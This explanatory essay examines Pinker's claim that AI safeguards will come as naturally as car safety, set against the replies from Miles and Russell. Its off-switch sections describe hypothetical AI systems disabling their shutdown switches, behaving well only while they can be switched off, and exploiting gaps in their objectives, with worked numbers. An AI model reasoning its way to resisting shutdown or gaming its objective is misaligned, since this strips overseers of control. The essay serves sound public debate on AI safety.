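# Steven Pinker's claim that engineers will build safeguards into AI

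## Pinker's case that AI will be made safe like other technology

Steven Pinker is an experimental psychologist at Harvard University, widely known for his books on language, the mind and human progress. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in essays before and after it, he argues that people have no good reason to fear artificial intelligence (AI) running out of control. He compares AI to technologies like the car and the table saw, and expects its makers to find and fix faults as they go. He considers the stories in which AI wipes out humanity to be like other failed prophecies of doom. Critics such as Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, reply that nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards Pinker expects.

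The claim that engineers will simply build safeguards into AI is a fairly close paraphrase of Pinker's position. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) found it "bizarre to think that roboticists will not build in safeguards against harm". In "Existential Threats", a chapter of his 2018 book that also appeared in adapted form in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he wrote that AI, like any other technology, is "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". He did not use the word "simply", but he did think that ordinary common sense would be enough for the job.

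### The terms of the dispute

A *safeguard* here is any design feature, test or rule meant to keep a system from doing harm, such as a seat belt, a crash test or a speed limit. An AI system's *objective* is the measure its builders design or train it to score well on, such as points in a game. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. This can fail even when the system does very well on its objective, because the measure may leave out something its builders care about. Pinker calls this difficulty the Value Alignment Problem in his 2018 text. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he finds the same worry in the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in the 1950s compared a learning machine to a djinn with no obligation to decide as its owners would have.

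The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify, since it was good only at chess. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an *existential risk* as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

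The paperclip thought experiment also comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears nobody any malice. It turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. The goal is arbitrary on purpose, and Bostrom suggests a mundane way for it to arise: a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. (He did not conclude that people should never build such a thing. The same paper ends by recommending superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care".)

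### The 2015 answer: time, and no motive

In 2015 Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers, asked what they thought about machines that think. Pinker replied that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, just as it always had been. He thought progress was "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave time to design fail-safe precautions and plenty of room to learn from each partial version, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He argued that people who feared a system would pursue one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, at the expense of another, such as human safety, were assuming AI would arrive too fast for anyone to design such precautions. Making AI safe, he wrote, would take the same common sense that went into food processors, space heaters and automobiles, without special rules of robotics or a new moral philosophy.

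Pinker's 2015 argument is a reason to expect good precautions if AI comes slowly, but not if it comes fast.

He then asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. He says stories of machines that depose their masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he finds it telling that so few prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no urge to dominate. This is a fair reply to *The Terminator*. It is a weaker reply to the paperclip machine, which also has no urge to dominate but resists interference because a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips.

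### The 2018 argument in five steps

The chapter of 2018 is longer and more careful. In the Popular Science version it runs like this:

1. Intelligence is not a wish to dominate. Being smart means finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, cleverness comes bundled with ambition because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who barbecue themselves so that people can eat.
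2. Intelligence is not a boundless power. Pinker calls it "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to do certain things. Knowledge grows when someone tests explanations against the world, and a faster processor doesn't remove the need for the testing. So he expects no sudden leap from a clever machine to an all-powerful one.
3. The disaster scenarios refute themselves. They require designers gifted enough to build an omniscient and omnipotent AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested. They also require an AI that can rewire human brains, yet wreaks havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.
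4. Weighing conflicting goals and reading a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence. An engineer couldn't forget to install them, because a system without them would not be intelligent.
5. So AI is like any other technology. Its makers develop it bit by bit, design it to meet many conditions at once, test it and keep adjusting it. (Pinker borrows a line here from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that civil engineers don't talk about bridges that don't fall down, they just call it building bridges.)

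Pinker's conclusion that engineers will build in safeguards depends most on steps 3 and 4, which are that builders will test a powerful system properly before they rely on it and that a capable system will understand what its builders meant. It also depends on the gradual progress in step 2, because testing and adjusting take time. In step 2, Pinker also calls artificial general intelligence, a machine able to handle any sort of problem, a "barely coherent" idea, but he could be wrong about that and still be right about safeguards.

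Step 1 matters mainly for whether a machine would switch off its safeguards. Bostrom and Pinker agree on this step. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and he warned readers against picturing superintelligence as a kind of person. He concluded that a machine could end up with almost any goal, including a terrible one, while Pinker concluded that it needn't have a bad one. Both conclusions follow from the shared premise, but neither shows how likely a bad goal is.

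Popular Science gives two kinds of evidence for gradual progress. The first is the state of AI at the time. A photo-captioning program had labeled an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and a slight change in the scoring rules could confuse a game-playing program. These examples were a fair picture of AI in 2018 but are now dated. The second kind of evidence is more durable. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that has designed a faster chip for itself and now has to manufacture it, which takes fabrication plants, energy, and materials from all over the world. Pinker concludes that without human cooperation, the AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

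### Do the scenarios refute themselves?

"Self-refuting" is a strong term for these scenarios, because it means that their premises contradict each other, and brilliance does not contradict carelessness. Pinker has identified two pairings that he considers very unlikely, and the strength of his argument depends on his reasons for thinking so.

Pinker trusts the designers because of the modern culture of safety, and he has real evidence for this. But he makes Bostrom's scenario sound sillier than it was. Bostrom's superintelligence outperforms the best human brains but is far from omniscient, and nobody gives it control of the universe. Bostrom supposes that it gets its way by planning better than the people who would stop it, and that even on an isolated computer it might persuade its handlers to let it out. His scenario requires only that the programmers make one serious mistake that their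 tests miss, which could happen even if they test carefully.

Pinker's best point about the machines themselves is that nobody would buy one that took orders too literally. He says that only in a television comedy does a robot told to "Grab the waiter" lift the maître d' over its head. Such a machine would be useless, and its makers would notice within minutes. This would largely answer the paperclip story if the danger there were a misunderstood order. But Bostrom placed the mistake in the goal itself, and his machine may understand perfectly well that its makers wanted something different.

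The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, objects to the same point. He admired the book, and he doesn't think AI is the most urgent problem facing humanity. But he sees a "fundamental tension" between the argument about understanding (step 4 above) and steps 1 and 2. If intelligence is a bundle of tools with no goals of their own, then a great deal of it could serve an end that looks insane to everyone else. People already use great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. Pinker could answer that reading intentions is one of the tools, and that any useful AI will have it. That seems right, but having the tool doesn't determine what the AI will use it for.

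Aaronson also responds to Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer: "Don't build one." He replies that humans did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He adds that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain, since anyone could copy the code.

### The record that makes the comparison attractive

Pinker's comparison is supported by how much safer other technology has become. He reports that the American death rate per mile driven fell almost twenty-four-fold between 1921 and 2015. By his count, about 650,000 more Americans would have died since 1980 if that year's rate had persisted. An airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash was under five in a million in 1970, and by 2015 it had fallen a hundredfold. The trend on the roads has continued. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA,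 reports 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2026, with deaths down for the sixteenth quarter in a row.

In his 2019 essay, Pinker uses this record against people who warn of dangerous AI. He says they write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers would one day "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines". He adds that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent. By his own numbers, that is too high for accidents at home, though the declines are still remarkable. His newspaper essay *The Enlightenment Is Working* (Pinker 2018) gives declines of 96 percent for car accidents and 99 for plane crashes, but 92 for fire, 90 for drowning and only 59 for falls.

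Engineers share the credit with many others. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, the federal government's Charles Kahane calculated how much the devices themselves contributed. He starts with actual deaths in modern cars and calculates how many people would have died as each device is removed in turn. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with air bags. Without the air bags, 510 would have died. Without the belts as well, 879 would have died, and with an old rigid steering column too, 1,000. Across all vehicles and technologies, his total is 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012.

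The devices saved fewer than 1,000 people a year until the first federal standards took effect in 1968. The number rose most steeply between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to about 11,300, when states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Engineers had invented the seat belt long before, but much of its benefit came only after these laws. In 2012, belts still accounted for more than half of the lives saved.

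Pinker notes that, contrary to the usual story, the death rate fell more steeply *before* the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and before the safety laws that followed. This fits with Kahane's finding only if the early gains came mostly from things Kahane doesn't count. Pinker lists candidates such as better highways, traffic policing and driver education. For later years he adds Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a group founded in 1980 that lobbied for higher drinking ages and lower alcohol limits and helped make drunk driving shameful. Pinker says the death rate fell sixfold between 1950 and 2009. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles, including the wider use of belts, cut an occupant's risk by 56 percent between 1955 and 2012. The two measures don't match exactly, but dividing one by the other leaves a further factor of roughly two to three to be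 explained by changes in roads, drivers, policing and medicine.

Manufacturers did not always want the safeguards that engineers had ready. Ford offered seat belts and a padded dashboard in 1956, but Pinker records that the package failed to sell, and the features took another decade to become mandatory. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, the researcher Hugh DeHaven noticed that rigid steering columns impaled drivers, but carmakers did not want to deal with his findings. Collapsible columns became standard only in 1967, more than a decade after he published, and had saved nearly 80,000 lives by 2012.

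So the record is good evidence that a rich society makes its machines safer over time, but weaker evidence that engineers will do so unprompted. In his more careful statements, Pinker credits "governments and engineers".

He also says that they did it by using feedback from accident statistics. Aviation works the same way, with investigators examining the wreckage and the black box after every crash. This reliance on feedback is the part of the analogy most open to objection. In 2002, Bostrom listed automobile accidents among the hazards that people learned to manage by trial and error, and argued that this method cannot work for existential risks because nobody gets to learn from the error. One reply, in Pinker's 2015 answer, is that the errors will be small and come early, in partial versions that people can still repair. His case depends more on whether AI's failures will give fair warning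 while the stakes are low than on the nature of intelligence.

### What he conceded, and the costs of alarm

In the Popular Science version, Pinker wrote that "no one can prophesy that a cataclysm will never happen" and that he was offering no such assurance. This concession applied to catastrophes in general. He went on to treat climate change and nuclear war as serious and unsolved, and placed AI among scenarios that are "more dubious".

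He also thinks that talk of doom does harm of its own, and Pinker made that case in a 2018 essay for *The Globe and Mail*, likewise drawn from the book. False alarms can be catastrophic themselves: fear of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. People have only so much worry to spend, and exotic threats compete with real ones for it. The greatest danger, to his mind, is fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to look after themselves and those they loved. (A survey like this can't show that the gloom caused the attitude.)

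Pinker suggests that fear of AI repeats the mistake of the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming, and places that had done little came through just as well. In his opinion, probabilities can't justify the fear of AI, because a stated probability for an AI catastrophe only reflects someone's confidence. He still held this view in 2023, in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, where he complained of people who stack one dubious assumption on another until they are far beyond experience. But his objection to probabilities applies equally to claims that the risk is tiny, and he himself refers to the "minuscule or unknown probabilities" of such scenarios.

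Pinker grants in the same essay that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real", so the harm alarm causes doesn't show whether this particular alarm is false. In his own history of accidents, alarm helped make people safer. In the middle of the 20th century, American fire departments turned from fighting fires to preventing them. As Pinker tells it, terrible blazes prompted the change, photographs of firefighters carrying dead children publicized it, and presidential commissions issued reports with titles like *America Burning*. Sprinklers and smoke detectors followed. He could fairly answer that those campaigners were responding to deaths that had already happened.

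## Robert Miles's reply that the safeguards are the unsolved problem

Robert Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, then left a doctorate in AI to explain AI safety to the public. He did this first on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and later on his own channel. In his 2019 video *A Response to Steven Pinker on AI*, he replied that nobody yet knows how to design the safeguards Pinker expects. He has argued the case at greater length in two interviews, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021) and Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* (2025).

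Pinker likes the line that engineers don't talk about bridges that don't fall down. Miles uses a similar comparison against him in the 2025 interview, imagining engineers who argue over whether a skyscraper's chance of collapse is 80 percent or under 5, then decide to build it and find out. Even the lower number would be absurd. Before anyone builds something that could kill many people, he says, people expect "a coherent, technical argument" for why it won't. The engineers need a model in which the building stands, and they need to have checked its assumptions and logic very carefully. They could still be wrong, but only because of something the model left out.

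In 2021 Miles told Clearer Thinking that the AI field lacks a "really strong technical story" for why its current methods will produce systems that act safely. He described safety research as the attempt to supply one. Somebody still has to do that work, and Pinker's confidence that engineers will do it doesn't show that it is possible.

The way developers make AI also makes it harder to safeguard. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is far more certain of disaster than Miles is, told Clearer Thinking in October 2025 that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Developers run a training process and get a system whose inner workings they did not design, unlike a bridge designer, who chooses every beam. They therefore have no obvious place to add a safeguard.

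Miles is holding a young technology to the standard of a mature one. People built bridges for thousands of years before anyone could calculate the load on a beam, and they learned from the ones that fell. The lack of an argument that AI is safe is also not evidence that it is dangerous. Miles accepts this and offers separate reasons to expect trouble. Pinker, for his part, has an answer to the charge that he simply assumes the safeguards will exist.

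### "Well, yes; that's the point"

Pinker gave that answer to a different critic. In the Salon article *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2019) attacked the 2018 chapter. Much of the article is about quotations, but it also disputes Pinker's claims about AI. Torres wrote that researchers worry about keeping control of algorithms smarter than people, and that no serious expert expects a robot uprising. Torres also objected that Pinker had listed Stuart Russell among the experts who doubt that AI threatens catastrophe. Russell agreed by email that this was "an incorrect characterization". The article also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who raised more or less the same question as Miles when he wished Pinker would explain what would stop an advanced AI from making catastrophic mistakes.

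Pinker replied in an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He accused Russell of a "two-step" common among people who sow fear of AI, in which they imagine outlandish technologies "without obvious safeguards" and then announce that we must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker wrote. He argued that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, when even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He added that Russell had listed five ways to manage the risks, which Pinker saw as reasons why the fears were ill-conceived.

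The email makes clear that both sides think AI needs safeguards, but they dispute whether those safeguards are "obvious". A food processor's lid has to lock before the blade will turn. Its designers knew exactly what the hazard was, the lid removes it, and the blade can't plan a way around the lid. Pinker doesn't name an equivalent safeguard for a system that can make plans. Russell's list doesn't provide one either, because a plan for managing a risk still has to be carried out. In a debate with Pinker the following year, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell said that even his own preferred approach faced "many, many really difficult research problems".

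Russell also used the debate to defend people who describe disasters. He told Pinker that if engineers propose to run molten sodium through a reactor, someone has to ask what happens when the sodium meets the water on the turbine side, and that the culture of safety consists of asking such questions. Pinker agreed about anticipating failures and conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". But he thought the example of an AI giving everyone tumors to study cancer was too far-fetched for an engineering discussion. Miles partly agrees with Pinker about the examples. He told Clearer Thinking that any specific story will sound silly and probably isn't what a real system would do, and he dropped one of his own stories partway through the interview because he didn't like it.

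Pinker and Miles disagree about the Y2K scare in the same way. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for averting disaster to a salesman of elephant repellent. Miles told Shapira that "it was nothing because there was big drama", meaning that people panicked, went through the critical software and fixed it. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres points out that Pinker's own source, a newspaper article with a short documentary, described legitimate concerns as well as hype. Pinker has the better kind of evidence, because some places barely prepared and had no trouble, though some of them may have been running software that somebody else had repaired. Either way, the programmers of 1999 knew what a repaired program looked like, whereas Miles's complaint is that nobody yet knows what a safe AI would look like.

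### Knowing what people meant

Miles's first reason to expect trouble is that a system can understand a wish without acting on it. Scott Aaronson had already noticed a tension between Pinker's confidence that a capable system will understand people's intentions and his separation of intelligence from goals. Pinker separated the two even more firmly in 2020, when he called what you want and how to get it "two logically independent questions".

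If they are independent, then what people want is one more fact about the world, which a clever system will get better at discovering. Whether the discovery changes what the system does depends on its objective. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a company that sets its salespeople revenue targets, so they bring in deals with plenty of revenue and hardly any profit. The salespeople surely know that the company wants profit, and the ones who understand the bonus scheme best can probably exploit it best.

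A natural repair, which Miles takes seriously, is to make "do what people want" the AI's objective. He thinks that writing this objective by hand is hopeless, much as it was hopeless to write rules for telling dogs from cats by their pixels. Programmers solved that problem by training a system on labeled pictures. They could likewise collect examples of outcomes that people liked and disliked, train a separate system to predict people's verdicts, and use its predictions as the AI's objective.

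When the first system searches for whatever scores highest, it can find outcomes unlike anything in the examples, and the predictor's scores for those outcomes may be worthless. Miles illustrates this with a well-known picture of a panda, which an image classifier gave a 60 percent chance of being a panda. Researchers then added a faint, carefully chosen pattern that looks like static, and the classifier gave the new picture a 99 percent chance of being a gibbon. The two pictures look the same to a person. Miles guessed that the altered panda scored higher as a gibbon than any picture of a real gibbon the classifier had processed.

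That classifier had learned very little about animals, which weakens the example. A better predictor should make fewer such mistakes, so Pinker could reasonably expect them to become rarer as AI improves. But the search system would also improve, and it needs to find only one mistake it can exploit.

Pinker has another way out, which is to say that a machine like this isn't intelligent. In the email he granted that a machine with only one goal would be artificial, but "not in the least bit I". Russell's reply in the 2020 debate seems right. If "intelligent" means always behaving as we would wish, then intelligent machines are safe by definition, and the question becomes how to create one. A company that tried and failed would still have a powerful machine on its hands, whatever word Pinker preferred for it. (Pinker's single goal is a separate matter. Russell thinks that a long list of goals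 has the same problem if it leaves anything out.)

### Why a machine might disable its off switch

Pinker asked in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. Miles's answer relies on *instrumental goals* rather than a survival instinct. A system seeks these goals because they help with almost any other goal.

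Miles imagines a robot whose objective is to put a cup of tea on your desk. A vase stands in its path, and nobody has told the robot that vases matter. You see that it is about to hit the vase and run for the off switch. Switching the robot off would prevent it from delivering the tea, so it treats you as an obstacle and stops you. A smarter robot might steer around the vase only while you could reach the switch.

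This applies only to general systems, which plan about the world at large. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays Go far better than any person, plans only about the board. Its power cable isn't on the board, so no move can protect it. A general system's plans can include the cable and the people near it. Pinker wrote in Popular Science that he knew of no projects to build such a system. Torres replied that there were at least 45, one of them at Harvard.

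Suppose, for illustration, that a robot scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 for not finishing, and that there is a 20 percent chance someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch, which lowers its score by 0.1, its expected score is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. A robot that picks the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even though the score gives no value to survival or power in themselves.

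An engineer might try to fix this by rewarding the robot when someone switches it off. That makes the switch less of a threat, but it also gives the robot a third option, which is to cause its own shutdown.

| Reward for shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Bring about a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 9.7 | 9.94 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 12 |

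If shutdown earns a reward of 12, the robot does best by getting itself switched off at once. It might press the switch or frighten somebody into pressing it. If the reward is 10, the robot has no reason to prefer working, and the slightest effort or risk of failure makes shutdown the better choice.

A reward between 9.5 and 10 works in this example. The width of that range is the reward the robot loses by disabling the switch divided by the chance of a shutdown (0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5), so the range narrows as the robot gets better at disabling switches. The range also shifts with the robot's chance of finishing the task. If the robot falls behind and has only a 90 percent chance of finishing when left to work, the task is worth 9 to it, and a reward of 9.7 is too high.

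A more modest goal doesn't help either. The robot in the example already has one, since it can get at most 10 from the task. Miles made this point with a system told to put a million dollars in a bank account and no more. The system can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it always has some reason to check again or to overshoot by a wide margin.

In the 2020 debate, Russell outlined his preferred approach, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want. In the example, such a robot might treat a hand reaching for the switch as a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose people reach for it only when carrying on would do harm valued at −20. Disabling the switch is then worth 8 + 0.2 × (−20) − 0.1 = 3.9, and the robot does better to leave it alone. This improvement lasts only while the robot believes that the person may know better. With these numbers, once it expects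 carrying on to be worth more than 0.5 even when someone objects, it will disable the switch again. A further problem, Russell said, is that such a machine could influence what people want, and nobody knows which kinds of influence are reasonable.

### The iPhone and the bee

In the same debate, Pinker addressed the argument that a system must protect its own existence "at all costs" because it can't achieve its goal if it doesn't exist. He described the argument fairly but called it a fallacy. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down, and that nobody would buy a phone programmed to whine and disobey as its power ran low. He also gave the example of a bee that dies when it stings an intruder, because its programming serves the colony and not the bee.

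The iPhone shows that a complicated machine needn't protect itself, which refutes anyone who thinks that self-preservation comes with intelligence by definition. But a phone doesn't compare futures in which it is on with futures in which it is off. Like AlphaGo, it is a tool, and it supports Pinker's preference, stated later in the debate, for "tools that solve specific problems" over general goal-driven systems. If companies built only tools, much of Miles's worry would go away. Pinker's point about buyers also holds, as long as the fault shows up in the shop. Customers would return a phone that whined, but Miles's smarter robot would give them no reason to return it, because it behaves well for as long as they can switch it off.

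The bee example helps Pinker less. It shows that a living thing can put another goal ahead of its own survival, but the tea robot would do the same if wrecking itself were the best way to deliver the tea. An instrumental goal such as survival is worth pursuing only while it serves the main one. The bee also stings whoever interferes with the hive, so beekeepers need protection from it even though it isn't selfish and has no wish to rule over them.

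Russell replied that he knew of no serious thinker who believed the danger was a will to dominate. He credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the argument that a powerful optimizer will seek computing power and other resources under almost any list of goals, because they are useful. In 2022 Pinker was still writing about people who imagine a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". He had stated and rejected the argument about instrumental goals two years earlier, though readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a forum post, suspected that he had never encountered it.

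He was right to reject "at all costs". In the worked example, keeping the switch from being used is worth only 2 to the robot, so the robot would leave the switch alone if disabling it meant losing more than that. Engineers know a good deal about making a switch hard to tamper with, such as putting it in another building, giving several people access to it, and cutting the power from outside. These measures could well be enough for a weak system, but how hard a lock is to get past depends on who is trying. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell complained of people who propose to "switch them off", as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that.

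## Whether many goals and careful testing would be enough

Pinker and Russell debated in June 2020 on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Pinker argued that ordinary engineering practices can already make AI safe, because engineers design for many goals at once and test what they build. Russell thought that neither practice would be enough for a machine more capable than people.

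### "Building bridges"

Pinker quoted Russell's remark about bridges back to him. He said that AI that avoids idiotic mistakes is just AI, and that its safety isn't an extra. Russell had made the remark in an interview, which Pinker didn't name in the debate or in Popular Science.

Russell's campaign at the time suggests a different reading. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter urging researchers not only to make AI more powerful but also to make sure it does what people want. That March, in an interview published as Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he defended the goal of making AI "provably aligned" with human values. The bridge remark fits this campaign. Civil engineers don't treat strength as optional, and Russell wanted AI researchers to think about safety in the same way. Pinker used Russell's description of what the field should become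 as a description of how it already worked.

Pinker could point out that thousands of people signed the letter, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, so the field was not indifferent. About 300 research groups also applied for money to work on the problem, which suggests they didn't think anyone had solved it.

Russell also sees a limit to the comparison. On unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 40*, he said that computer science students need to understand more than their technical discipline because some AI systems, unlike bridges, may be starting to think or take part in a democracy.

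### One goal or many

Pinker's example was the car. Its designers give it more than the single goal of getting from A to B as fast as possible. They also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He had made the same argument about his Cuisinart in the email on Why Evolution Is True.

Russell called the distinction between one goal and many "a complete red herring". He said that theorists have studied decisions with several goals for more than 50 years, and that Uber's software weighs several when it plans a ride to the airport. Because goals conflict, a system with many of them still needs a way to decide which overall result is best. In effect, it ranks possible futures and tries to bring about the top one. Adding a goal changes the ranking but doesn't guarantee that it matches what people want.

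Russell thinks any list people write will leave something out. Existing lists of human values cover the things people argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. They don't mention the color of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but plenty of people would be upset if somebody turned it orange with pink stripes.

He also said that a powerful optimizer will typically set whatever the list omits to an extreme value. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of water between a power station, farms and a river, but its objective counts only power and farms. Each of these two scores ten times the square root of the water it receives, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. The best split is 50 units for power and 50 for farms, which gives a total score of 141.4. The river gets nothing, because any water left in it would lower the score.

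The engineers see the dry riverbed and require at least 20 units for the river. The controller now leaves exactly 20. But nobody thought to list a nearby wetland, which the controller can drain for another 15 units of water. It would lose 11 points for the pumping.

| Rule | Water for the river | Score if the wetland stays | Score if the controller drains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum for the river | 0 | 141.4 | 140.7 |
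| At least 20 units for the river | 20 | 126.5 | 126.8 |

Before the new rule, the extra water wasn't worth pumping. The rule protects the river but leaves less water for power and farms, which makes the wetland's 15 units more valuable, so the controller drains the wetland. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible*, much of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* consists of examples in which patches like this fail. An order to make as many paperclips as possible without killing anyone is still dangerous.

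Not everything missing from the list is in danger, though. The river lost its water because the power station and the farms could use it. The controller would have no reason to change the color of the sky unless doing so produced more electricity. It also needed a pump to reach the wetland. If it could only open and close two valves, it could do no harm there, however good it was at arithmetic. This limit on what a system can do is an advantage of the specialized tools that Pinker prefers. Omissions become more dangerous as a system gains more ways to act and gets better at finding new ones.

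The history of Pinker's example supports both men. Early cars had no catalytic converters. American carmakers fitted them in the 1970s, after decades of smog and the passage of a law limiting exhaust fumes. The converters did not reduce carbon dioxide, which engineers were not yet trying to limit. So engineers do design for many goals, but they often discover that they left one out by seeing the damage that results.

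Russell made a similar point using the example of fossil fuels. He borrowed an argument from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares a corporation to an algorithm that maximizes a badly designed objective, such as quarterly profits. On this view, the fossil fuel industry has already outwitted the rest of humanity, even though people warned about the danger a century ago. Pinker had a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the harm they do to others. Pinker's explanation is probably more accurate as history, but it doesn't rebut Russell's, because harm that nobody has to pay for is left out of the objective.

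Pinker repeatedly pointed out that the frightening stories all give the machine one goal. He asked whether AI researchers really needed a warning against building an all-powerful system to maximize human happiness. Russell invited him to write down the correct goal in his next paper, so that people like Bostrom could look for ways it would fail. Pinker could fairly say that no car designer has had to write down everything people care about. But the driver supplies most of what car designers leave out, and a system that makes and carries out its own plans would have to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

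Russell again proposes a machine that is unsure what people want. In the water example, the controller would treat its instructions about power and farms as evidence of people's wishes, and it might ask before drying up the river. Slate Star Codex describes a difficulty with this. Suppose a robot has good evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't discover this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, including a separate price for every minute of the year, it can't learn anything general. Russell acknowledges that nobody has a working system that solves this. So his remedy may also rely on an incomplete list, in this case of the things the machine thinks people might want.

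### What testing can establish

Pinker also wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before they gave it control of anything. Russell agreed that they should test, but he said people can't adequately test even ordinary software, so he thought it optimistic to rely on tests for something more powerful than the whole human race. As an example, he said Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit.

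He had the operation wrong. The Pentium bug, which became public in 1994, affected division. It came from missing entries in a table that the chip used to divide. But his point about testing still holds. If a fault affects one calculation in ten billion, a billion random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it.

Russell said that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, would have caught the error. Chip designers have grown more willing to use it, partly because of the Pentium bug. The case supports Pinker's claim fairly well, since the bug embarrassed Intel, did little lasting harm and led the industry to improve its methods.

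Russell thinks AI is much harder to verify because engineers would have to prove something about the machine and the world together. He told Quanta Magazine that they can sometimes do this, as with an air traffic control program that has to keep real airplanes apart. Engineers describe the airplanes mathematically, assuming only that they accelerate within certain limits, and then try to prove that no two can collide. The proof applies to real airplanes as long as they stay within those limits. It's hard to imagine a similar description of everything that people, companies and governments might do in response to an AI.

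Russell argued that testing a powerful AI would mean simulating the entire world and every way the system could use it. That standard is too strict, because engineers never test everything. If a beam holds 10 tons and then 20, they don't need to try 15, since a good theory of beams covers the loads in between. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict how a system will behave in situations they haven't tested. The lack of such a theory is a better objection to relying on tests than the impossibility of simulating the world, and it is close to Miles's complaint about the missing technical argument.

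Pinker answered that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict everything an AI might do, it's also too complicated for the AI to predict everything people will do, because people react in chaotic ways. He also repeated his point from 2018 that even a very fast machine has to learn about the world by experiment. He concluded that the kind of superintelligence in the disaster scenarios is unlikely to exist.

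Russell accepted part of this, calling the idea of a system that could predict the next hundred years in detail "complete nonsense". But a machine needn't know everything to be dangerous. He had told Quanta Magazine that chess programs don't work out the whole game. They look about a dozen moves ahead and guess how useful the resulting positions are, which is enough to beat the best human players. A partial search like this would not give a tester a guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover every case.

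Pinker's argument is more persuasive as a reason to expect clumsy failures before skillful ones. A machine that has to learn by experiment will make mistakes, and some of them should be easy to see.

### Whether engineers should talk about catastrophe

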